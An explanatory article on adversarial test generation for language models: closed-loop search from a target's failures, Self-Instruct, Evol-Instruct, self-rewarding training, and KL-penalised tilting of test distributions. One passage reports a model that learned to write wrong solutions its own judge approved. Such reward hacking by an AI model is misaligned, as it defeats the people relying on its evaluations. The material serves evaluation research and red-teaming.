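# Evolving adversarial tests from a target model's failures

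## What it means to evolve tests against a model

Evolving tests against a language model means evaluating it with tests that change in response to its results. One model writes test cases, a second model attempts them, and the second model's failures guide the next batch. After several rounds, the batch consists mostly of cases the second model handles badly. Researchers use the method to look for wrong answers in mathematics, law or general knowledge, and for misconduct such as helping with a harmful request.

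Ordinary evaluation uses a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that is the same for every model. The contents of an evolved test set instead depend on which model the search targeted, which model wrote the tests, and when the search stopped. Readers need to know all three to interpret a score on it.

### The loop

The procedure has five steps.

1. Start from seed tests, usually items from an existing benchmark or a handful that people wrote.
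2. Have a language model, the *generator*, write variants of them.
3. Give the variants to the *target model*, which is the model under test.
4. Mark the target's answers. A *judge*, which may be another model or an ordinary program, compares each answer with a *reference answer*. For a sum this is the correct result; for a test of conduct it is a rule about what an acceptable reply looks like.
5. Use the marks to choose which tests to keep, or put the failed ones into the generator's prompt as examples, and go back to step 2.

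The rewriting in step 2 comes from Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct, two methods that use language models to write training data. Step 5 makes the procedure a search.

A simple example is a word problem in which a juggler owns 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, a given fraction of the golf balls is blue, and the target must find the number of blue golf balls. In the first round, the generator writes twenty versions, two for each of ten fractions, with varied names and objects. A short program computes the reference answers. The target gets nineteen right and misses one that uses 2/7, answering 12 instead of 24. That problem goes back to the generator with a request for more like it. In the second round, sixteen of the twenty new problems use 2/7, and the target misses eight, all of which use 2/7. Its error rate has risen from 5% to 40% without any change to the model.

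Those counts are invented, but the weakness is real. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) built about 100,000 versions of each of nine word problems and ran them on three small models. One of these was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, which they ran at low reasoning effort. On a juggling problem like this one, about 82% of its failures were on versions with the fraction 2/7. They counted a failure only when the majority of several attempts at the same version were wrong, so these are not random slips.

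The *test distribution*, the probabilities with which a procedure produces different test cases, changed between the two rounds. In the *base distribution*, the one used before any feedback from the target, each fraction had probability 1/10. After one round of feedback, 2/7 had probability 8/10. Neither round used the *deployment distribution*, the requests that real users or systems send to the model, so the example gives no information about how often people ask for two sevenths of something. Further rounds can move the tests further from real requests, which is called *drift*.

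*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) evolved new problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. For each problem, GPT-4o described the skill involved and wrote five rewrites. Another call to GPT-4o checked that each rewrite had a correct answer and still tested that skill. Three models from a pool of six then attempted the rewrites that passed. The three rewrites that were hardest for those models on average became examples in the next round's prompt, and the process ran for three rounds. The accuracy of one target, Qwen3-4B, fell from 87.8% on the original problems to 52.1% on the evolved ones.

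Human annotators judged 96 of 100 sampled problems correct, so bad problems cannot account for most of a 36-point fall. Some still get through, because a search for failures will keep an unsolvable problem as readily as a hard one. One rewrite, for example, had lost the time limit its question depended on, so nobody could have solved it.

### Open loop and closed loop

The search also may not explain all of that 36-point fall. Rewriting a problem may make it harder even if nobody looks at the target's results, and comparing the original benchmark with the final one doesn't separate this effect from that of the search. Generation is an *open loop* if it ignores the target's results and a *closed loop* if the results steer it. To attribute any of the fall to the steering, one has to run both with the same generator and compare them.

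Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, came close to this comparison. They gave GPT-4o a sample of legal reasoning questions and asked it to write new ones. In one condition, the sample was random and unlabelled. In the other, they also showed GPT-4o which questions the target had missed and how it had reasoned. The second condition produced markedly harder questions for both Llama-3.1-405B and another copy of GPT-4o, and the advantage grew as the sample increased to between 16 and 32 questions. Even in the first condition, GPT-4o received feedback on whether its new questions had beaten the target, so the loop was not fully open and the experiment may understate the benefit of feedback. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, found a similar gain when feedback guided the choice of topics.

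The yield is poor, though. The checking model that Brown and colleagues placed after the generator rejected 40% to 70% of the proposed questions, depending on the subject.

### Why people do this

Fixed benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close together, near the best score yet seen, that noise could explain the differences. They placed 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks in their two highest classes of saturation. That count depends on a generous allowance for noise, because their formula treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. Without that allowance, most of the benchmarks move to a different class, although their order changes little. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks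 did so, too few to support a firm conclusion. The paper recommends, among other things, continuing to refresh the questions.

Benchmarks also leak into training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the routes as scraped repositories, blog posts and worked solutions, fine-tuning sets with benchmark-like questions, and developers who include the items on purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports what four base models wrote when they could continue after answering a test question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other items from the same test, word for word and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K this way. With no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.2 to 68.6, and it falls from first to last among the four models. This correction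 is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items without the leak. A freshly evolved test cannot have leaked yet, but a target that has memorised the seed may still score higher because the new test resembles it.

Some failures are also too rare for any benchmark to catch. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Suppose a model fails on one request in 100,000. A thousand random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding even one failure, but a billion requests would produce about 10,000. By Kim and colleagues' arithmetic, measuring that rate by random sampling with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with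 Proper Evaluation*, regard plain sampling as computationally infeasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A search that moves toward failures can find examples with far fewer runs, provided the failures cluster as the 2/7 errors did.

### Human writers before generators

The first generators were people. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers gave crowd workers a passage and one of the three labels, and asked for a statement that fit the label but would fool the model. Workers saw the model's prediction immediately and could try again. At least two other people had to confirm the label before an example counted. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the collected data and started another round,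 for three rounds in all. Between the first and second rounds, the share of examples that were confirmed model errors fell from 18% to 8%, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The target models, BERT and RoBERTa, were tiny by present standards, but the process already had every part of the current loop, including the check on the tests.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform with four tasks, and *Dynatask* (2022) describes later projects that other groups ran on it. Kiela and colleagues argued for adversarial writing on the grounds that a model's worst behaviour matters more than its average behaviour once people depend on it. They acknowledged that writers who try to fool a model produce unnatural text, that the resulting data may depend too heavily on the particular model in the loop, and that the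 method is expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about a dollar to write and verify, against 50 to 64 cents for comparable examples from ordinary collection, and they expected the price to rise as models improved. Using a language model as the writer removes most of that expense but doesn't solve the other two problems.

### Three uses, three kinds of evidence

Researchers can use evolved tests to show that a failure exists, to estimate how often it occurs in deployment, or to rank models. Much confusion about the method comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

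One example is enough to show that a failure exists, regardless of how the search found it or what the test distribution was. The test must be solvable and within the rules of the task, the reference answer must be right, and the failure must recur when somebody runs the test again. Because a model's output varies from run to run, a failure may recur only some of the time. Jones and colleagues call the share of sampled outputs that show a behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*, and found many queries for which it was below 1% but not zero. "Failed in 3 of 200 attempts" is therefore a much better report than "failed". Not finding an example is only weak evidence that the failure doesn't exist, since another generator or a longer search might have found one.

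Estimating how often a failure occurs is harder, because the search has deliberately oversampled failures. The 40% error rate in the juggling example describes the second batch of problems and nothing else. It is possible to undo the oversampling if the probabilities are known. Write P(z) for the probability of test z under the base distribution, Q(z) for its probability under the evolved one, and f(z) for 1 if the target fails and 0 if it does not. The estimate of the base failure rate from N evolved tests is then

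(1/N) × Σ f(z) × P(z)/Q(z).

In the example each failure has weight 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, so eight failures count as one. One in twenty is 5%, the rate from the first round. The correction works only if Q still gives some probability to every kind of test on which the model can fail. Kim and colleagues ensure this by mixing the base distribution back in at a share of 10% to 50%. For one pairing of model and word problem, their method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for equally tight bounds. For every other pairing the reduction was seventeenfold or less, and there was almost no reduction for one pairing where the failures were more common and more spread out.

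Two obstacles remain to estimating the failure rate in real use. Unlike a template with ten fractions, a generator that rewrites freely does not come with a table of P and Q. And even a perfect correction only recovers the base distribution, which in Kim and colleagues' study was a uniform choice among template values. Estimating the rate in deployment also requires a sample of real requests or an argument that the base distribution resembles them. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a small sample to the most dangerous in a large one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. But they assume that both sets of queries come from the same distribution, and a closed loop deliberately changes the distribution as it runs.

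A test set built from one model's failures is biased against that model, so using it to rank models may be unfair. The first round of Adversarial NLI is the extreme case. Its test set contained only examples that BERT had got wrong, so BERT scored zero, while RoBERTa, with the same training data for the task, scored 47.6%. On SNLI, an ordinary benchmark for the same task, the two were 1.3 points apart. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test sets against 18 models in turn and found that the ranking could change considerably with the choice of filtering model. The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended on the most doubtful labels. A fair ranking therefore needs *held-out models*, which played no part in selecting the tests, or at least tests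 that every compared model played an equal part in selecting.

Using each model equally to select the tests may not be enough to make their scores comparable. Liu and colleagues balanced the use of all six models in their pool, and the evolved GSM8K problems were much harder for every one of them, yet the scores ended up closer together than on the original benchmark. Mistral-7B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 22 points on the original problems but led it by 13 on the evolved ones. Llama may have benefited from leaked GSM8K items, or the search may have happened to find a kind of problem that Llama handles badly. Because both models helped select the tests, we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

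## The three methods it builds on: Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and self-rewarding models

The techniques for writing and marking tests with a language model come from research on training data. A pre-trained model can only continue text, so developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on thousands of instructions paired with good answers. This step is called *instruction tuning*. People used to write the pairs by hand, but between 2022 and 2024 researchers gave more and more of that work to models. Self-Instruct has a model write new tasks, Evol-Instruct has it make existing tasks harder, and self-rewarding training has it mark its own answers. A test loop can take most of its parts from these methods, but a tester should reverse some of their design choices, because the designers wanted examples that a model could learn from.

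### Self-Instruct

In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one worked example. Their generator was the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning and rarely did what a prompt asked. The method relies instead on the model's ability to continue a list of examples.

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that the model wrote earlier, and have the model add new ones.
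2. Have the model decide whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. The prompt for this contains 31 examples of both kinds.
3. Have the model write a worked example, first the input and then the output. For classification tasks, reverse the order: choose the label first, then write an input to fit it.
4. Filter the results and add the survivors to the pool.

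The reversal in step 3 corrects a bias in GPT-3, which tended to write inputs that fell under one label when it wrote the inputs first. For the task of detecting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. A tester can likewise fix the reference answer first and then ask for a question that fits it, much as Adversarial NLI gave crowd workers a label before they wrote a statement.

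The main filter compares wording. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The similarity is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in the two texts. "Write a short poem about autumn" and "Write a short poem about winter" share five words out of six, so their similarity is 10/12, or 0.83, and the filter rejects whichever comes second. "Compose six lines of verse on autumn" shares only one word with the first instruction, so its similarity is 2/13, or 0.15, and it passes, although it asks for nearly the same thing. Simpler rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions that are too long or too short, and examples whose output repeats the input.

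The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions, with one example each. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, 58% had an acceptable output, and 54% met all three criteria.

Despite these errors, fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own output raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, an early OpenAI assistant trained on private user data and human labels, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that even a flawed example can be useful, because it usually has the right format or is partly correct. Having a stronger OpenAI model rewrite all the outputs improved the result by another 10% in human evaluation.

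A test set can't tolerate wrong outputs, because the output becomes the reference answer, and a wrong reference answer can cause a correct reply to be marked as a failure. The output is also the field that GPT-3 got wrong most often. Current models make far fewer of these mistakes, but when a generator writes both a question and its answer, the answer still needs an independent check.

The gains from adding more generated instructions nearly levelled off after about 16,000 on 252 new tasks that the researchers wrote to resemble practical requests, and after a few hundred on the 119 language tasks. The researchers also expected the method to help most with requests common in the model's pre-training data and least with unusual ones, though they did not measure this. If they are right, a tester who relies on undirected generation will get many ordinary questions and few that expose a rare weakness.

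### Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct to control difficulty, which Self-Instruct leaves to chance. Its starting point was the 52,000 instructions of Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers had generated in the style of Self-Instruct with a later OpenAI model. Evol-Instruct rewrites each instruction instead of asking for new ones from a list of examples. Five of its six operations, which the paper calls *in-depth*, make an instruction harder:

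- **Add constraints:** impose one more requirement.
- **Deepen:** ask about the subject in more depth or breadth.
- **Concretise:** replace general concepts with specific ones.
- **Increase reasoning steps:** demand several steps where a simple thought would have been enough.
- **Complicate the input:** attach material that the answer has to use, such as a program, a database table or a web page.

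For these operations, the researchers prompted the model to write a version that is "a bit harder" for well-known systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 but that people can still understand and answer, and let it add only 10 to 20 words. They wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the trained model generalise worse. For the sixth operation, *in-breadth* evolving, they prompted the model to write a new instruction from the same domain, similar in length and difficulty but rarer.

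Each round applies one of the six operations, chosen at random with equal probability, to every instruction, so about five in six rewrites are meant to make the instruction harder. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT wrote and answered the new instructions. Over four rounds, about 624,000 calls to the model expanded the 52,000 instructions to 250,000.

The following invented example takes one instruction through four rounds.

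| Round | Operation | Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | How long does a tap that runs at 12 litres a minute take to fill a 60-litre bath? | 5 minutes |
| 1 | Add constraints | The same, if the plug leaks 2 litres a minute | 6 minutes |
| 2 | Increase reasoning steps | The same, but the leak starts only when the bath is half full | 5.5 minutes |
| 3 | Deepen | The same, and how much water leaks away before the bath is full? | 5.5 minutes, 6 litres |
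| 4 | Add constraints | The same, but the tap slows to 2 litres a minute after the first 4 minutes | The bath never fills |

The first three rewrites are harmless. In the fourth, the bath holds 45 litres when the tap slows down, and from then on exactly as much water leaks past the plug as the tap adds. This could be a clever trap or an accident, and the procedure has no way to distinguish the two. In-breadth evolving would have replaced the bath problem with a new one, which might have asked how long a still that yields 4 litres an hour takes to fill a 30-litre cask.

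After each rewrite, Evol-Instruct applies four elimination rules. It discards the new version if any of these holds:

1. ChatGPT considers it equal to the old version in its constraints and in the depth and breadth of the question.
2. The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words.
3. The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words such as "the" and "of".
4. The new version contains phrases copied from the evolving prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

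The old version then returns to the pool unchanged, for another attempt in the next round.

The "sorry" rule exists because a short apology often means that the answering model is struggling. In training data, such a pair would mostly teach a model to apologise, but a tester may be looking for exactly the questions that the model can't handle. If ChatGPT apologises and says it can't solve the fourth bath problem, the rule deletes the case. It would also delete the correct reply "Sorry, the bath never fills". A confident but wrong "6 minutes" passes all four rules and goes into the training set, because none of them checks whether an answer is right. When a question gets an apology, a test loop should send it to a validity check instead of removing it.

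The paper's evidence that the instructions became harder is also weaker than a tester needs. ChatGPT rated their difficulty from 1 to 10, and its ratings rose with each round. But ChatGPT had also written these instructions after being prompted to make them harder, and nobody measured whether models got more of them wrong. A high rating may reflect a question that is longer or more elaborate but no harder to answer, or one that makes no sense.

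The instructions worked as training data. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on 70,000 of them. On 218 test instructions, human annotators gave the resulting model, also called WizardLM, a win rate 12.4 points above that of Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. On the hardest test instructions, the annotators preferred WizardLM to ChatGPT by 42.9% to 35.0%, but GPT-4, used as a judge, rated ChatGPT higher. *WizardLM* attributes the disagreement partly to the annotators' preference for tidy formatting. These models are long obsolete, but the disagreement still matters for anyone who evolves open-ended tests, because the choice of judge decided which model came out ahead on the hardest items.

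### Changing the evolving prompt itself

How to make a task harder depends on the subject. Asking for a faster algorithm makes sense for a programming task but not for a letter of condolence, so people had to write new evolving prompts for each field. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave that job to a model as well. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, starts with a general prompt that tells the generator to list ways to complicate the instruction, make a plan, carry it out by adding the usual 10 to 20 words, and review the result. A second model, the *optimizer*, then improves this prompt.

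At each step the generator evolves a batch of ten instructions. The optimizer reads the successive versions, describes what went wrong and revises the prompt accordingly. It does this five times in parallel, which yields five candidate prompts. Each candidate then evolves a separate set of 50 instructions, and the one with the lowest failure rate goes on to the next step. The failure rate is

λ = (number of failed rewrites) / (number of instructions in the set).

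"Failure" here means a bad rewrite of an instruction, not a wrong answer from a target model. Simple rules detect it from the reply to the rewritten instruction. If the reply starts with "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark, the rewrite has probably turned a task into a statement. If the reply contains "please provide", the rewrite is missing information. In one case, the original instruction asked the model to classify "dog, cat, ant", and the rewrite specified seven categories and seven criteria but left out the animals.

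The optimizer also found faults that these rules would miss. Zeng and colleagues ran the starting prompt on 200 GSM8K problems and collected examples of faulty rewrites. In one, the number of oranges a girl owned had become 36 to the power of 7. Another gave the price of chicken as both $3 and $2 per kilogram. A third, about how many crackers a man ate, added that he stood on one foot, blindfolded, reciting the alphabet backwards. A problem about discounted shoes became easier because the rewrite included the answer. Anyone building a validity check can use these examples as a list of faults to look for.

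Auto Evol-Instruct produced better training data than the fixed prompts on most measures. With GPT-4 as the generator, Mistral-7B scored 70.7% on GSM8K after training on Auto Evol-Instruct's problems, compared with 63.2% for ordinary Evol-Instruct and 56.9% for the original problems. Ordinary Evol-Instruct did better with the same model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. In a GSM8K experiment, results improved with the number of revision steps up to about 12 and then fell quickly, possibly because the prompt had accumulated superfluous instructions. The comparison set has only 50 instructions, so each failed rewrite changes the failure rate by two percentage points, and small differences between candidate prompts may well be noise.

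A tester could keep this method but change what it optimizes, for example by selecting the prompt whose valid rewrites cause the most errors in the target. Without that change, the method favours rewrites that a model can answer without asking for clarification. This is a useful minimum requirement for a test, but it gives the generator no information about the target's weaknesses.

### Smaller models can be better evolvers

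*Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a stronger model makes a better generator. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B evolve the same instructions, and did the same with Qwen-2 models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. A single larger model answered all the evolved instructions, so that differences in the answers could not affect the comparison. The researchers then fine-tuned six other models on each dataset.

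The small models' instructions usually gave better results. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 67.1% on GSM8K after training on the small Llama's instructions and 64.2% after training on the large one's. On the programming test HumanEval, however, the same model did slightly better with the large Llama's instructions.

Hui and colleagues attribute the result to the small models' more varied output. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The large Llama gave its most likely token a higher probability on average than the small one did, and its rewrites varied less. The small model's instructions were also more difficult, according to a model's ratings. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove that the wider spread of probability caused the result.

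By the third round, nearly 70% of the small model's rewrites of the Alpaca instructions were rated "very hard", and models trained on that round's data became worse at following instructions and writing code, though not at mathematics. The researchers describe many of these instructions as difficult to understand, so some may have been unclear rather than demanding. They reduced the damage with a filter that penalises instructions whose wording is improbable according to a language model. Training on the quarter of the data that this filter kept gave slightly better results than training on the whole set, while filtering by length made the results worse.

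The experiments measured how much a model learned from the instructions, not how many valid failures the instructions exposed, so they don't show that small models write better tests. They still give testers a reason to try a smaller generator, provided they compare generators by the number of failures that are confirmed by checking.

### Self-rewarding models

Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct generate tasks but don't provide a good way to judge the answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as the judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written instructions with answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. Each further iteration worked as follows.

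1. Take a new prompt.
2. Have the current model write four answers to it.
3. Have the same model score each answer out of 5, three times, and average the scores.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. If their scores are equal, drop the prompt.
5. Train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

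The scoring prompt awards one point each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for being useful, for being clear and well organised, and for expert quality without padding. With this additive prompt, an early version of the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, compared with only 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality. Without training on examples of evaluation, the model's scores usually converged on 4 out of 5, and the researchers could form only 541 preference pairs in one iteration, compared with 3,964 in the main experiment.

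On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate rose from 9.94% in the first iteration to 15.38% in the second and 20.44% in the third. The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. At the time, the most exciting part of the result was that the model's judging improved along with its answers.

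Some of the gain may come from style. The average answer more than doubled in length over the three iterations, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to score higher. In their own blind comparison on 50 instructions, they also judged the later models better, as GPT-4 had. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third iterations, and scores on a science test fell too. The method seems to have taught the model to present what it knew more attractively without making it better at reasoning.

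In the main self-rewarding experiments, a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the prompts in advance, using the eight-example recipe and filters of Self-Instruct. In a side experiment, the researchers checked by hand whether the trained models could write prompts themselves. They could in all 30 cases, although the later models tended to also answer their own questions. The researchers still took the examples in the generating prompt from the original human data, and they did not tell the model which earlier prompts it had answered badly.

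### What happens when a model marks itself for longer

Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations and expected the improvement to level off eventually. Later work found that such a loop can stop working because it runs out of differences to learn from, or because the model learns to satisfy the judge without improving its answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, observed the loss of differences in Llama-3.1-8B. Over four iterations, the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers, as GPT-4o-mini scored them, shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. The mathematics of DPO explains why this matters. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the size of a training update is proportional to

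(1 − σ(r)) × ‖∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)‖.

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and ∇ is the gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely. The factor 1 − σ(r) lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the model already strongly favours the preferred answer. If the two answers are nearly the same, their gradients almost cancel and the model learns almost nothing. The researchers therefore took rejected answers from the original model when those were worse, and preferred answers from a temporary, further-trained model when those were better. With the same amount of computing, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 19.69% to 29.44%. A test loop can stall for a similar reason if the target fails every test in a batch, because the marks then no longer show which tests are more revealing.

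The other danger is that the model reinforces its own mistakes. *CREAM* (2024) found that overconfident marking fills the training data with unreliable preferences, especially in small models of around 7 billion parameters. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves an extreme version of the problem for a system that samples several answers and rewards the most common one. Training drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives 12 as the answer to the juggling problem 60% of the time and the correct 24 the other 40%. Training with this reward will push it towards answering 12 every time.

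*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic theoretical result with the same limitation. It proves that repeated rounds of training can overcome a poor starting model. The quality of the starting model is measured by κ, the average of 1/p over all prompts, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If p is always 1/4, for example, κ is 4. A high κ can make a single round of training fail, but under the paper's assumptions its influence shrinks exponentially with further rounds. However, the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which is simpler than Yuan and colleagues' scoring prompt. The theorem also guarantees only that the model becomes confident in its most likely answer, not that this answer is right.

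*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which self-evaluation training continued long after accuracy had stopped improving. Accuracy then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve as a judge. Giving the judge true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The problem can also appear in open-ended writing, where *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports stories with stray strings of symbols in the middle of a sentence.

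Most test loops do not train the target, so they avoid the most serious form of this problem, but they still select tests by a judge's marks. If the judge fails to recognise some kind of failure, the search will miss it too, and if the judge wrongly rejects some kind of answer, the search will collect more and more tests that elicit it. Using related models for different roles adds another bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human raters and with unrelated models, and found that most judges favoured answers from their own model family. The easiest protection is to mix in some items with known answers and check how the judge marks them.

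### What the three originals leave out

When the target in the juggling example failed on the fraction 2/7, the closed loop produced more problems with 2/7, which none of the three original methods would have done.

Self-Instruct doesn't test whether a model can solve the tasks it generates. Its similarity filter would also reject most of the sixteen variants that exposed the weakness, because two juggling problems that differ only in a few names and numbers have a ROUGE-L similarity well above the 0.7 cutoff.

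Evol-Instruct picks the operation at random, so it treats a problem with 2/7 and a problem with 1/2 alike. The only sign of failure it uses is a short apology in response to an instruction, and it then removes that instruction. The steering is therefore weak and directed away from failures. The apology also comes from ChatGPT, not from the LLaMA model that the data will train.

Self-rewarding training comes closer, because it scores answers from the model being trained. But it uses the scores only to select answers, so they don't affect the supply of prompts. If all four answers to the 2/7 problem were wrong and received the same score, the procedure would drop the prompt, although a tester would especially want to keep it.

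Members of the WizardLM team later used a target model's failures to choose its training data. In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected 276,000 instructions and, one portion at a time, had Llama 3 70B judge the target's answers against those of stronger models. For the first stage of training in each round, they kept the instructions on which the target lost and trained it on the winner's answers. All the instructions came from a fixed collection, so a loss on one problem didn't lead to new problems like it. More recent training methods, such as *EvoMCP* (2026), use the student model's results to plan the next round of tasks.

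| Method | What it adapts | Signal it uses | What happens to the target's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Tasks | Difference in wording from earlier tasks, plus simple validity rules | It never looks for them |
| Evol-Instruct | Difficulty, sometimes topic | Random choice of operation, then four elimination rules | It ignores them, and discards rewrites that draw a short apology from ChatGPT |
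| Self-rewarding models | Answers and judge | The model's scores for its own answers | They can affect training but not the choice of new prompts |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | Evolving prompt | Share of rewrites that went wrong | It never looks for them |
| Arena Learning | Selection from a fixed collection | Losses to other models | It trains on them but writes no similar instructions |

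## Turning failure into a search objective

A closed loop needs a rule for how strongly a failure should change the next batch of tests. In the juggling example, a single miss raised the share of problems with the fraction 2/7 from 10% to 80%, but that miss didn't justify choosing 80% over 20% or 100%. Researchers have a formula for this choice in *self-play* training, where a *challenger* model sets tasks and a *solver* model attempts them and learns from the results. A tester can use the same formula by treating the generator as the challenger and the target as the solver. The main difference is that a solver changes between rounds, while a target under test does not.

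### Difficulty minus distance

Let x be a test, p(x) its probability under the base distribution, and r(x) a score for how difficult the target finds it. The simplest score is the target's failure rate on x. The loop looks for a new test distribution q that maximises

E_q[r(x)] − β × KL(q‖p).

The first term is the average difficulty of tests drawn from q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. It uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

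KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

This is zero if q and p are the same, and it grows as q gives more probability to tests that were rare under p. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. The positive number β sets the penalty for each nat.

Without the penalty, the best q would consist entirely of the hardest tests. With it, the best distribution is

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all tests, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a standard result, and Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, base a search method on it. The proof is short. Solving the formula for the score gives r(x) = β log(q\*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it, for any candidate q, into

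β log Z − β × KL(q‖q\*).

The first part is the same for every q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at q = q\*.

The meaning of β is easiest to see by comparing two tests, a and b:

q\*(a)/q\*(b) = p(a)/p(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

So if one test is harder than another by β, the search objective multiplies its starting odds relative to the other by about 2.7. If r is the failure rate, a β of 0.25 multiplies the odds by 2.7 for every 25 percentage points of extra failure, and a β of 0.1 does so for every 10 points. A very large β leaves the base distribution almost unchanged, while a β near zero leaves only the hardest tests. For any β, a test with zero probability under p also has zero probability under q\*, so the choice of base distribution limits what the search can find.

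### What β does to a measured failure rate

Suppose that 90% of the requests to a model ask for a single fact, 9% ask for a calculation, and 1% ask for a timetable that meets several conditions. The model fails on 2% of the facts, 20% of the calculations and 80% of the timetables. The formula gives these shares:

| | Base | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 90% | 68.6% | 3.5% |
| Calculations | 9% | 14.1% | 2.1% |
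| Timetables | 1% | 17.3% | 94.4% |
| Measured failure rate | 4.4% | 18.0% | 76.0% |
| KL divergence from base, in nats | 0 | 0.37 | 4.15 |

For example, the weight of timetables at β = 0.25 is 0.01 × exp(0.8/0.25), or 0.245. The three weights add up to 1.42, so timetables make up 17.3% of the total.

The measured failure rate rises from 4.4% to 76%, although the model doesn't change. Reported without β, or some other measure of distance from the base, the 76% mostly reflects how hard the search was pushed. At 4.15 nats from the base, the search can't go much further, since a test set made up only of timetables would be 4.6 nats away.

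The share of calculations first rises from 9% to 14%, then falls to 2%. A loop that selects too strongly for failure therefore rarely tests calculations, the model's second weakness, even though they cause 41% of all failures under the base distribution and timetables cause only 18%. Every kind of request keeps some probability, so a tester who knows the shares can still recover the base failure rate by reweighting.

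The tilted distribution has the highest average difficulty of any distribution within the same KL divergence of the base. In the example, no mix of these requests within 0.37 nats of the base has a failure rate above 18%. Reporting both numbers shows how high the failure rate could get if the requests shifted by that much.

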